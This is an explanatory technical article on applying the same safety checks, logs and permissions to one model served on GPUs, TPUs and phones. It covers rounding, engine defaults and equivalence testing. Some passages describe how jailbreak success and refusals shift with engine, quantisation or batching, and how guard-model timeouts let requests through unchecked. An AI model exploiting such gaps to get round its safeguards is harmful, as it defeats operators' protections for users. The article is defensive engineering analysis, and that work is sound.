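# Applying the same safety checks, audit logs and permissions to AI systems on different hardware

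## What runs beneath an AI model, and where checks, logs and permissions sit

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and instructions for the arithmetic that turns one piece of text into the next. Software runs the model by loading the weights onto a chip and doing the arithmetic there. For large models, that chip is nearly always an accelerator, which is designed for this kind of work: a graphics processing unit (GPU), usually from NVIDIA; one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs); Amazon's Trainium; or the neural processing unit (NPU) in a phone.

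Companies that offer a model to the public put controls around it. A safety check can refuse, block, flag or escalate a request, an output or an action. A permission determines which person, program or model may use a given device, model, tool or piece of data. An audit log records requests, decisions and settings so that someone can later establish what happened. An operator that runs one model on several kinds of accelerator will usually want the same controls on all of them. Whether this is possible depends largely on the software between the model and the chip.

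A company might run an assistant on a GPU cluster for most customers, on a cloud provider's TPUs for the rest, and in a smaller version inside a phone app that works with or without a connection. In this example, the data-centre model has 27 billion weights and the phone version has four billion. The larger model is the same size as Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google Cloud offers for one-click deployment on TPUs through vLLM, an open-source inference engine (the software that loads a model and produces its output). A platform is a particular combination of chip, driver, compiler, inference engine and settings, so this assistant runs on three platforms.

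### Why one model ends up on several kinds of chip

Supply and price are part of the reason companies run models on more than one kind of chip. A company that can run its model only on NVIDIA's GPUs has to take what NVIDIA can deliver, at NVIDIA's price, while one whose software also runs on TPUs or Trainium can use whichever chips are available. Anthropic serves a single model on three kinds of chip. The engineering work needed to switch has kept many others on the chips they already use. Developers first tuned PyTorch, the framework behind most AI models, for NVIDIA's hardware, and The Stack reported that running it on other chips has taken a significant amount of extra engineering. Chip owners such as Google and Amazon, which have an interest in promoting their hardware, are now paying for some of that work. LMSYS (2026) announced a partnership to bring SGLang, an engine that runs on hundreds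 of thousands of GPUs, to Google's TPUs. In *Pluggable PyTorch LLM Inference Architecture with vLLM and AWS Neuron Backends*, Biran (2026) argued for Amazon's chips because serving has outgrown any single vendor.

Location and latency also affect the choice of hardware. A customer's data may have to stay in a region where only one kind of accelerator is available, and a nearby server responds sooner than a distant one. Running the model on the user's phone removes the distance altogether. *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), an analysis for Google by the security consultancy NCC Group, lists privacy, availability without a network and lower latency as the main benefits of running a model locally.

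Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, because code that suits one can waste another's capacity. On GPUs, vLLM originally coordinated many separate programs that exchanged data. The TPU's compiler works best when developers write code as if for a single large device and let the compiler divide the work. The Google team behind the TPU version of vLLM therefore changed that design. It also wrote a new kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator) for attention, which relates each word to the earlier ones. The team reported nearly five times the throughput of its first prototype, from February 2025. At a fifth of the throughput, an operator would need about five times as many chips for the same traffic, so few operators will give up chip-specific code just to make their platforms alike.

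### One request, from the app to the chip

Suppose a customer types a request to find their tenancy agreement and email it to their landlord. The request first reaches the application, which is the company's own code. It consists of the screen, the standing instructions sent with every request, and the tools, which in this case are a file search and an email function. Outsiders can read this code only if the company publishes it. The GPU and TPU platforms can use the same code unchanged, but the phone needs its own build.

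In the data centre, the application passes the request to a gateway, a service that identifies the caller, enforces quotas and picks a server. The company or its cloud provider writes the gateway, and a provider's managed gateway is usually closed to outsiders. The gateway handles text and account details and does none of the model's arithmetic, so the same one can send requests to servers with GPUs or TPUs. A phone running a model offline has no gateway.

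The next layer is the inference engine, which can look the same from outside on different platforms but work differently inside. The TPU plugin keeps vLLM's interface and telemetry, but by default it runs model code rewritten for TPUs where such code exists and vLLM's common code otherwise. The same command can therefore start different code on GPUs and TPUs. This may matter to an operator who has tested a safety check on the GPU cluster, although the Google team wrote that "for most users, this is an implementation detail." vLLM's *Serving LLMs on Tenstorrent Hardware* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Tenstorrent chips. The request format and client code stay the same, but the scheduler differs and part of the process of choosing each word moves onto the chip. For phones, *EngineAgent* (2026) explains that engines such as llama.cpp and ExecuTorch first convert the model on another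 computer, where they compress the weights, merge operations and attach kernels for the target hardware. The phone then runs the finished package, so it holds a different file from the servers.

*Tokens and sampling.* The engine first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score z, and the engine turns the scores into probabilities:

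p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. With only two possible tokens, scored 2 and 1, T = 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and T = 0.5 gives 88% and 12%. Engines treat a temperature of zero as an instruction to always pick the highest-scoring token. Another setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens before the draw. The engine draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so one different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

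Engines also have their own default settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models and prompts on one NVIDIA H100 GPU and changed only the engine. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference software and 61.9% on the engine Ollama. Much of the gap came from defaults that users would not easily notice. Ollama penalised repeated words, and switching that penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. It also added a start-of-text marker to prompts that the researchers had already formatted, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points.

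*Batching.* To produce one token, an accelerator has to read nearly all of a standard model's weights from memory. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the resulting workload as many small matrix multiplications with heavy memory traffic. Engines therefore group customers' requests into batches. With 32 requests in a batch, one pass over the weights yields 32 tokens instead of one. Many engines add and remove requests at every step. The size of the batch can change how a kernel divides up its additions, and therefore how it rounds, so other customers' traffic can affect the exact numbers behind one customer's answer. Pape and colleagues used a batch size of one to keep this effect out of their main results; when they raised it to four, the outputs of vLLM and SGLang shifted slightly. The phone, with a single user, normally has a batch size of one.

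The compiler and the kernels sit below the engine. The compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) notes that most models share a small set of kernels: matrix multiplication, attention, the routing of tokens among specialised sub-networks, and sampling. Chip vendors, engine projects and operators all write kernels. In *From JAX to VLIW*, Toulme followed eight lines of code through the TPU's compiler and counted 71 optimisation passes, which merged about 25 operations into six. One pass replaced a division by 64 with a multiplication by 0.015625. The results are identical because 1/64 has an exact binary form, but the same change to a division by 10 could alter the last digits because 1/10 has no exact binary form.

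Vendors also change the compilers that operators already use. Neuron is the software for Trainium chips from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In the notes for Neuron 2.32.0, AWS warned of a move to native 64-bit integers and gave two settings that preserve the existing conversion to smaller integers.

*Number formats.* FP32 stores a number in 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. BF16 uses 16 bits and covers nearly the same range, but keeps only two or three digits. Between 4 and 8, its values are 0.03125 apart, so it stores both 5.00 and 5.01 as 5. INT8 and INT4 store whole numbers, with 256 and 16 possible values, and each group of weights shares a scale factor. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.33 is stored as 3 and read back as 0.3. Quantisation means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, and saving memory is a major reason to do it. The 27-billion-weight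 model needs 108 gigabytes in FP32, 54 in BF16 and about 13.5 in INT4. The phone's four-billion-weight model needs 8 gigabytes in BF16 and about 2 in INT4. Quantisation can also weaken a model's refusals. Operators can't use the most precise format everywhere, because not all engines support FP32. Pape and colleagues settled on FP16, another 16-bit format, for this reason.

The lowest layers are the accelerator chip, the firmware built into the device, and the driver that the operating system and other programs use to reach the accelerator. The chip's maker normally supplies all three. Versions matter here too. For example, NVIDIA requires every component of its driver to come from the same release.

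*Open and proprietary software.* How far an outsider can read this code depends on the vendor and on how the operator obtains the model. Of the 200 inference engines that Pape and colleagues surveyed in January 2026, 132 were open source, including all but one of the 121 that users host themselves. All 51 managed platforms, where a provider runs the engine, were proprietary. Further down:

- On NVIDIA GPUs, outsiders can read the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's core, and NVIDIA supports its Blackwell generation and later only with that open version. When NVIDIA first opened this code in 2022, *NVIDIA Surprises with Open Source GPU Kernel Modules* noted that the rest of the driver stayed proprietary. The 2020 licence for CUDA, the company's toolkit for programming its GPUs, forbids reverse engineering, as NVIDIA states there.
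- On TPUs the upper part of the compiler is largely open, through the OpenXLA project. The lower part is closed, and Toulme found its internal formats undocumented. PyPI's *libtpu* page, on the public index of Python packages, offers Google's core TPU library only as compiled files, without source code.
- On Trainium, AWS has opened its driver, its kernel library and a compiler for hand-written kernels, and says that it is still moving other parts of the software into the open.

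NCC Group warned that closed designs on personal devices make independent assurance harder and leave owners dependent on the vendor's security practices. The assistant's operator may therefore find that two platforms give different results but be unable to read the code responsible, in which case it has to test the platforms from outside.

### Where the controls attach

An operator can attach controls at several points on this path, though not every control fits every point.

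| Layer | Safety check | Log entry | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Rules for tool calls, such as asking the user before sending an email | Tools used and actions taken | Files and tools open to this user's assistant |
| Gateway | Content filter on requests and answers | Caller, time, filter decision | Who may call the model, and how often |
| Inference engine | Guard model or activation monitor | Model version, engine version, sampling settings | Which models the server may load |
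| Compiler and kernels | No separate check | Build, number format | Which approved builds may run |
| Driver, firmware and chip | No check on the meaning of text | Device, driver version, faults | Which programs may use the accelerator |

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. An activation monitor reads the main model's internal numbers while that model runs, so it needs an engine that exposes them.

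Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* shows one vendor's version of the upper rows. GKE is the company's service for running software on clusters of machines. The document recommends placing Model Armor, Google's content filter, between the application and the model's endpoint, because the cluster's machines have no access to content. It also recommends giving each agent its own account with only the permissions its work requires. It advises operators not to log the text of prompts and answers unless their policy explicitly permits it. A log that follows this advice could show that the filter blocked the tenancy request without showing what the customer had typed.

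On the GPU and TPU platforms, the tenancy request can pass through one filter, one set of accounts and one logging service. When the phone app is offline, it has to run its own filter and keep its own log on a device that belongs to the user. NCC Group lists ordinary users among the likely attackers of such systems, since some will try to disable the filters on a local model. It also notes that on phones with several user accounts, an overly broad permission could give the wrong person access to the model.

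Developers also control a model by training it to refuse certain requests. Google Cloud counts this behaviour as a property of the model, separate from the controls that an operator adds around it. The model generates a refusal as a run of tokens, with no dedicated switch or rule for it in the software. The refusal might begin because "Sorry" scored slightly higher than "Sure", and the accelerator computes both scores. If the scores are 5.01 and 5.00 and a kernel stores them in BF16, both become 5.00, and some other detail of the software determines which word comes first.

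Checks outside the model do not depend on those scores, but some can also vary with the hardware. A guard model, for example, is a neural network that runs on an accelerator with its own kernels and number format. A rule that the user must confirm every email involves no such arithmetic, so it works the same on any hardware, as long as the same code runs there and nobody can bypass it.

Pape and colleagues also ran DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on a standard set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Its vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points when only the engine changed. The result comes from one small model on one kind of GPU, so it isn't direct evidence about TPUs or phones. But the protection varied even though every run used the same weights, and therefore the same refusal training. An operator with several platforms therefore needs to check whether it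 can apply the same controls on every platform and, where it can, whether they have the same effect.

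## Four meanings of "the same check"

An operator that says its GPU, TPU and phone platforms apply the same check could mean four different things. Suppose the operator's assistant must not help anyone track a former partner. The operator enforces this rule with a guard model that scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks it at 0.9 or above.

In the loosest sense, platforms have the same check if they follow the same written rule, with each team building its own control to implement it. This takes little effort and may be all an operator can get when two platforms can't run the same software, but it guarantees only that the controls share a purpose. A list of forbidden words on a phone and a guard model in a data centre can both implement the rule, but anyone who avoids the listed words gets past the phone's check.

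An operator could instead require the same code and settings, so that every platform loads the same guard model, prompt template and threshold. Engineers can confirm this by comparing files, without running any prompts, but the platforms have to update together and the check has to fit on the weakest one. Even with identical files, differences in kernels and engine defaults can change the results.

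Requiring "the same check" can mean requiring the same decisions within a stated error, even if the code differs. For example, the operator might promise that the GPU and TPU platforms disagree on at most 0.5% of requests. The operator then has to test the platforms, and test them again whenever a driver, compiler or engine changes. The promise also has to state the test conditions, including batch size and text length, because an error rate means little without them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports a model in which batching disturbed about 55% of generation steps at one text length and none at another.

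The strictest meaning is bitwise identical results, where every number matches to the last bit, so every verdict matches too. This slows computation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* puts the slowdown from kernels that always add in the same order at about twofold. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured 1.3 to 1.5 times the usual latency for text classifiers in large batches and almost no increase for single requests. Both figures are for keeping results stable as batches change, which is a narrower problem than getting identical results from a GPU and a TPU. Identical results can also be wrong, since a guard model that misses a request on one platform will miss it on all of them.

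### What each control needs

| Control | Sameness to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The same decisions, with no margin for error | It compares names and numbers exactly |
| Guard model | The same code and settings, then the same decisions within a stated error | Rounding can move its score |
| Refusal by the main model | The same decisions within a stated error | Its wording can vary when its decision does not |
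| Audit log | The same fields with the same written definitions | Its values should differ when events differ |

An operator can enforce a permission exactly on every platform unless the permission depends on a model's judgement. If an assistant may send an email only when a guard model rates the text harmless, the permission varies between platforms as much as the guard model's ratings do.

The "score" field must mean the same thing in every platform's logs, but the logged values shouldn't be made to match. If a request scores 0.897 on the GPU platform and 0.903 on the TPU platform, and the threshold lies between them, accurate logs will show different scores and different verdicts.

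### Hard cases

*Equal refusal rates.* Two platforms can refuse the same share of harmful prompts but fail on different ones. Suppose a GPU platform and a TPU platform each refuse 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts. If both fail on the same 50, an evaluation of one also describes the other well. If their failures don't overlap, a person who can try both platforms gets help with 100 prompts instead of 50. The operator therefore also needs the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which the platforms reach different decisions, which is 0% in the first case and 10% in the second.

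Equal totals often hide differences of this kind. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public test records. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these the compressed model got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Singh's data concern compression and mostly exam-style questions, but gains and losses in refusals between two chips would cancel out in the same way.

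*A score beside the threshold.* Call a request's score on the GPU platform s and its score on the TPU platform s + d. If d is 0.01, the TPU platform blocks requests that scored between 0.89 and 0.90 on the GPU platform, and the two agree on everything else. Decisions flip only in a strip next to the threshold, and the strip is as wide as |d|. If scores near the threshold have density f, the strip holds a share f·|d| of all requests. Averaged over requests:

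share of decisions that flip ≈ f × average |d|

A density of 0.2 means a strip 0.01 wide contains 0.2% of requests. If the platforms differ by 0.01 on average, about 0.2% of decisions flip, or 2,000 in a million.

The average must be taken over requests near the threshold. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each test prompt 50 times on one accelerator while varying the other prompts in the batch. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If a guard model chooses between two tokens, "safe" and "unsafe", a shift of 0.05 in the gap between their scores moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.0125 but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.0005. Most customers' requests are plainly harmless and score near 0, so averaging over all traffic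 would make d too small. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern on three NVIDIA GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910, but they compared each device only with itself.

The calculation covers small numerical differences but fails when the platforms give the model different inputs. Kasa and colleagues trained 180 small classifiers for tasks such as sentiment and topic labelling. Numerical changes flipped labels only where the top two were nearly tied. Padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to one length, could shift the recorded positions of the real words in some models, which flipped even labels the classifier had been confident about. Moving classifiers from a full-precision GPU to a CPU with 8-bit integers changed between 0.3% and 5.6% of labels on average, depending on the type of classifier. To catch flips in borderline cases, the team used a reference setting to recompute the 22%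 of predictions with the narrowest margins, which caught all 44 flips in its held-out data.

*A stricter phone.* The phone's filter might block everything the data-centre filter blocks, plus some harmless requests. An operator can reasonably accept this by asking for "at least as strict" instead of "the same", particularly on an offline phone, where no one can review a doubtful request. The operator then needs a separate limit on refusals of harmless prompts, because a phone that refused everything would otherwise pass.

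A platform can have a higher refusal rate without being at least as strict on every prompt. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 15 models under different batch conditions and counted 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Batching made the models stricter on balance, but less strict on some prompts.

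*A check that times out.* Suppose the gateway waits 300 milliseconds for the guard model's verdict and then lets the request through. If the guard model misses that limit for 1% of requests on a busy TPU platform, 10,000 requests in a million reach the assistant unchecked, five times the number that flipped in the threshold example. Engineers wouldn't find the problem by comparing files, because the code and settings are identical, or by testing a quiet system. Blocking requests that time out keeps the protection, but it also rejects harmless requests when traffic is heavy. In either case, the operator's tests and logs should count a timeout as a separate outcome, because an "allowed" entry would suggest that the guard model had approved the request.

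### "It passed on platform A"

Testing the assistant on one platform takes less work than testing it on every platform, but the argument for doing so depends on four premises, each open to an objection. The assistant passed its safety evaluation on the GPU platform. The argument concludes that it is also safe on the TPU platform because that platform has the same weights, does the same arithmetic, runs the same surrounding software and has the same checks active. If all four premises held exactly, the two platforms would behave alike and the evaluation result would apply to both.

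*The same weights.* The GPU and TPU platforms can load the same weights in the same format, and the premise is true when they do. It is false for the phone, which runs a smaller model, and for a compressed copy of the large model, even if the copy does equally well on ordinary tasks. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, output quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

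*The same arithmetic.* Two platforms can compute the same formula but round differently. In the batching tests, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had seemed to depend on the batch. Twenty-two labels changed with vLLM's standard kernels, and none changed with kernels that keep the order of additions fixed. When Kadadekar read 63 apparent changes by hand, only 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16% across the full set of prompts. That would barely change an average refusal rate, but it matters more against someone who keeps trying prompts until one works.

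*The same surrounding software.* Engine defaults, such as Ollama's penalty on repeated words, make the surrounding software differ, but operators can correct most of them once they know about them. Pape and colleagues consider it impractical to remove all the remaining numerical variation, because it comes from optimisations that fast serving requires.

Two platforms have *the same active checks* only if the same checks actually run on both. A check can time out, or be skipped because an offline phone never contacts the gateway. The evaluation may also mislead. If the test prompts on the GPU platform passed through a content filter, part of the good result is due to the filter, and that part doesn't carry over to a platform without it.

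Part of the argument still holds. An operator can inspect the weights, software and checks directly, but has to measure the effect of differences in arithmetic. Suppose the GPU platform complies with no more than 5% of harmful prompts, and a test shows that the TPU platform's rate is within one percentage point of the GPU platform's. The TPU platform then complies with no more than 6%. This conclusion is weaker than "safe on B" and applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact serving setup that customers will use, which is simpler when the evaluation is easy to repeat.

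### Showing that two platforms agree

A small enough test will nearly always fail to find a difference. As Singh puts it, "Detection is not certification." If each platform refuses all of 20 harmful prompts, the results match, but either platform could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

Equivalence testing presumes that the failure rates differ by a meaningful amount until the data show otherwise. Before running anything, the operator sets a margin δ, the largest difference it will ignore. It then tests whether the data rule out a TPU failure rate that is higher by δ or more, and whether they also rule out one that is lower by δ or more. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, both pass when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within ±δ. With a margin of one point, an interval from −0.2 to 0.8 passes. An interval from −0.9 to 1.5 is inconclusive,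 even though it includes zero.

A real difference can also fall inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points between the two languages. A paired test detected a gap for four models, but none of the gaps exceeded 4.8 points. Whether ten points is too generous is a matter of judgement, so the margin has to be public and fixed in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found no numerical margin declared beforehand for any of them.

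The number of prompts depends on the design. If the operator draws a separate random set of prompts for each platform, and both fail at a rate of about p, then estimating the difference to within ±δ with 95% confidence takes

n ≈ 1.96² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

prompts per platform. For p = 5% and δ = 1 point, n is about 3,650. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Even 3,650 is too few for a dependable equivalence test, because two platforms with identical failure rates would pass only about one time in four. An 80% chance of passing takes roughly 8,100 prompts on each.

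The comparison needs fewer prompts if both platforms run the same ones. Separate sets add uncertainty because one platform may happen to draw harder prompts. When the prompts are shared, only those on which the platforms disagree add uncertainty. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that when neither version is worse, the variance of the difference is the disagreement rate divided by n. That rate replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. If the platforms disagree on 2% of prompts, 3,650 falls to about 770 and 8,100 to about 1,700. The saving depends on the platforms mostly failing on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on 9.5% of prompts and sharing prompts would save nothing.

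A model's answers can change even when the platform stays the same. Kübler and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, from NVIDIA's H100 GPUs to its older A100s. Accuracy changed by 0.14 points, while 2.73% of answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. Repeating the run on the H100s changed 1.31%. An operator should therefore measure how often answers differ between runs on the GPU platform before promising a disagreement rate for the TPU platform.

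Kübler and colleagues also give a test for whether a change has made a model worse. It counts only the prompts on which the two versions disagree. If neither version is worse, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Suppose the GPU and TPU platforms disagree on 30 harmful prompts, and the TPU platform is the one that complies in 21 of them. If neither platform were worse, the TPU platform would be the one that complies in 21 or more cases only about 2% of the time, so the operator has good reason to suspect that it is worse. A 15 to 15 split would give no reason to suspect either platform, but it wouldn't show that they are equivalent.

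Researchers differ on how much weight to give disagreement that produces no net gain or loss. Kübler and colleagues consider disagreement a poor warning sign, because two 8-bit versions of Llama each changed the marks on about 9% of questions but only one had measurably lost accuracy. Singh wants the disagreement rate reported next to the net change, because the net change hides it. Singh's practice seems better for safety checks. The net change shows whether average protection has fallen, but an operator that has found and fixed particular failures on the GPU platform also needs to know whether the TPU platform fails on the same prompts.

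Both platforms also need the same scoring method. When Singh changed only the rule for picking the final answer out of the same model text, measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Automatic scoring of refusals has similar problems, since most of the 63 changes that Kadadekar checked by hand were artefacts such as reworded refusals. A paired test with 1,700 prompts and 2% disagreement would produce about 34 disagreements, few enough for a person to read them all.

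## Why the same model answers differently on different platforms

When the assistant runs with the same weights on GPUs and TPUs but gives different answers, the cause may be rounding, different software settings or a fault.

### Rounding and the order of addition

On paper, a list of numbers has the same total in any order. On a chip the total can vary, because the chip rounds after each step. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only every second whole number. The sum of 256 and 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and the total comes out right:

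(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Formats with more digits make such rounding errors smaller. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. BF16 gives 1 in one order and about 1.008 in the other, while FP32 gives the same total both times. But with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last digits of the FP32 result too.

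A matrix multiplication consists of many sums, often with thousands of terms each. Adding the terms one at a time would leave most of the chip idle, so a kernel splits each sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the subtotals. For a sum of 4,096 terms, one kernel might use eight pieces of 512 and another 32 pieces of 128. Both are correct, but they round at different points, so their totals can differ. Many kernels keep the subtotals in FP32 and round to 16 bits only when they store the result, which makes the differences much smaller than in the example with 256. Even small differences can matter, because two nearly equal totals may round to different 16-bit values.

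The chip's design partly determines the order in which numbers are added. Tensor cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic in NVIDIA's GPUs, multiply small blocks of numbers and add several products in one operation. Programmers decide how to divide the work into blocks, but the hardware fixes the order and rounding inside each operation. TPUs have differently designed matrix units, so moving a model from GPUs to TPUs changes the arithmetic even if the source code stays the same. It is uncertain how much this contributes to differences in the model's answers. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied slightly more on NVIDIA's A100 than on its L40S under the same settings. They thought differences in floating-point hardware and memory were the likely reason, but did not test this separately.

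The number of chips also affects a model's answers. When a model is split across several GPUs, each one computes part of a sum, and the GPUs then add the parts together. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with four GPUs than with two, particularly in BF16.

Traffic can also affect the answer because it changes the batch size. With one request in the batch, a kernel may split each sum into many pieces to use the whole chip. With 32 requests, it has many separate sums to compute and may split each into fewer pieces.

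Researchers disagree about why a single platform gives varying answers at a temperature of zero. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads, so that the total depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a different explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that a typical pass through a model rarely contains an addition whose order depends on timing. The company argues that answers vary mainly because the batch size changes with the load on the server, on CPUs and TPUs as much as on GPUs.

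Some evidence supports the Lab's explanation. Pape and colleagues compared engines with the batch size fixed at one. Within SGLang and within Ollama, each model got exactly the same mathematics score in all twelve repetitions. If timing were the main cause, those scores should have varied. On vLLM, some models' scores did vary slightly, so fixing the batch size doesn't remove all the variation.

Results on batch size seem to conflict, but the two studies measured different things. Fu and colleagues used one device, changed the other prompts in the batch, and found that variation grew as the batch grew from two prompts to 16. Yuan and colleagues changed the number of GPUs and found more variation in batches of eight than in batches of 32. Neither result gives an operator a batch size at which answers will be stable.

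### How one token changes the rest of an answer

Rounding changes an answer only when it changes a token. Yuan and colleagues show a case where two runs of one model produced the same text up to a certain word. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. With the temperature at zero, the engine chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the two answers differed from that word on.

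Such near-ties are uncommon. Fu and colleagues recorded token probabilities over 50 runs and found that about 90% varied by less than 0.01%, while only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was similar in four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion weights, so a four-billion-weight model on a phone is probably about as exposed to this effect as a larger one.

Token flips are rare, but a longer output is more likely to contain one. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, a 300-token answer would be unchanged about 97% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning only about 37% of the time. A guard model that replies with one word has only one chance to flip, while a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it refuses or complies has thousands, although most flips will not change the decision.

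Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects test scores. They ran four models on vLLM under 12 configurations, one for each combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Weights and prompts stayed the same, and the temperature was zero. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

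| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the top-left figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. If 12 scores have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst are at least 17 points apart. Much of this spread comes from the small number of problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. Tossing a fair coin for each of the 30 problems would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so changing the configuration moved this model's score about as much as pure chance could.

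The results were less worrying on MATH500, the larger test. More than 90% of the same model's BF16 answers diverged at some point between configurations, but accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. Most of the diverging answers must have reached the same result through different steps, or new errors on some problems must have been offset by new correct answers on others.

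The two DeepSeek models, which reason at length before answering, varied most. On AIME'24 in BF16, the length of a typical answer from either model had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across configurations. FP32 removed nearly all of this variation but doubled memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues also built LayerCast, a hybrid that needs fewer computing resources than FP32.

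Averaging more runs can make test scores vary less between configurations. At a temperature of 0.7, the first model's average AIME'24 score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations with 16 runs per average, and 0.4 points with 64. An operator can reduce variation in safety evaluation results in the same way, but this doesn't reduce variation in the single answer each customer receives.

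All of these runs used NVIDIA GPUs, and the tasks were mathematics and programming. The results show how much rounding can change a long answer, but they don't measure refusals or the difference between a GPU and a TPU.

### Engine defaults

Engine defaults can cause larger gaps than rounding. Pape and colleagues compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference, changing only the engine. They tested five models with 4 to 30 billion weights on mathematics, science, factual questions and programming, at a temperature of zero.

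The largest gap was 16.6 points, between the reference and Ollama running DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The two gave different final answers to 27% of the problems. But for the three Qwen3 models, all the engines scored within 0.4 points of each other on the same problems.

Two of Ollama's defaults, the extra start-of-text marker and the penalty on repeated words, caused the largest gaps. Ollama added the marker even with the option that should leave prompts untouched. Removing it raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B by 8.3 points, slightly more than it raised the DeepSeek model's score. LMDeploy also added the marker for the DeepSeek model. Removing it there raised that model's score by 4.7 points, matching its score on llama.cpp and SGLang. Qwen3 4B has no start marker in its format, so this default did not affect it.

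The repetition penalty had a default strength of 1.1. In the usual scheme, this divides a repeated token's positive score by 1.1, so a score of 5.0 drops to about 4.5. The penalty discourages a model from repeating itself, but a mathematical solution has to repeat numbers and symbols. Switching the penalty off helped the DeepSeek model far more than Llama, which gained 1.7 points. Pape and colleagues changed one default at a time, and the DeepSeek model's two gains add up to 19 points. This is more than the gap they were meant to explain, so the effects must overlap.

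A default like this could also affect a safety check. If an engine counts the words of the prompt as already used, and a guard model's prompt contains the words "safe" and "unsafe", the penalty lowers the scores of both words. Scores of 5 and 4 would become about 4.5 and 3.6, and the probability of the higher-scoring word would fall from 73% to 71%, enough to change a verdict close to the threshold.

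Pape and colleagues repeated the mathematics test on a second NVIDIA GPU, the L40. The scores, in per cent, allow a direct comparison between changing the engine and changing the chip:

| Engine | DeepSeek model, H100 | DeepSeek model, L40 | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, L40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5 | 78.0 | 84.2 | 83.9 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 78.2 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
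| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 73.3 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 73.3 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 78.5 | 83.9 | 84.1 |

Changing the GPU moved no score by more than one point, while changing the engine moved the DeepSeek model's scores by up to 17 points. Both GPUs come from NVIDIA and run much the same software, so the comparison can't show how much scores would change on a TPU or a phone. It does suggest that an operator who finds a large gap should check prompts and settings before the chip.

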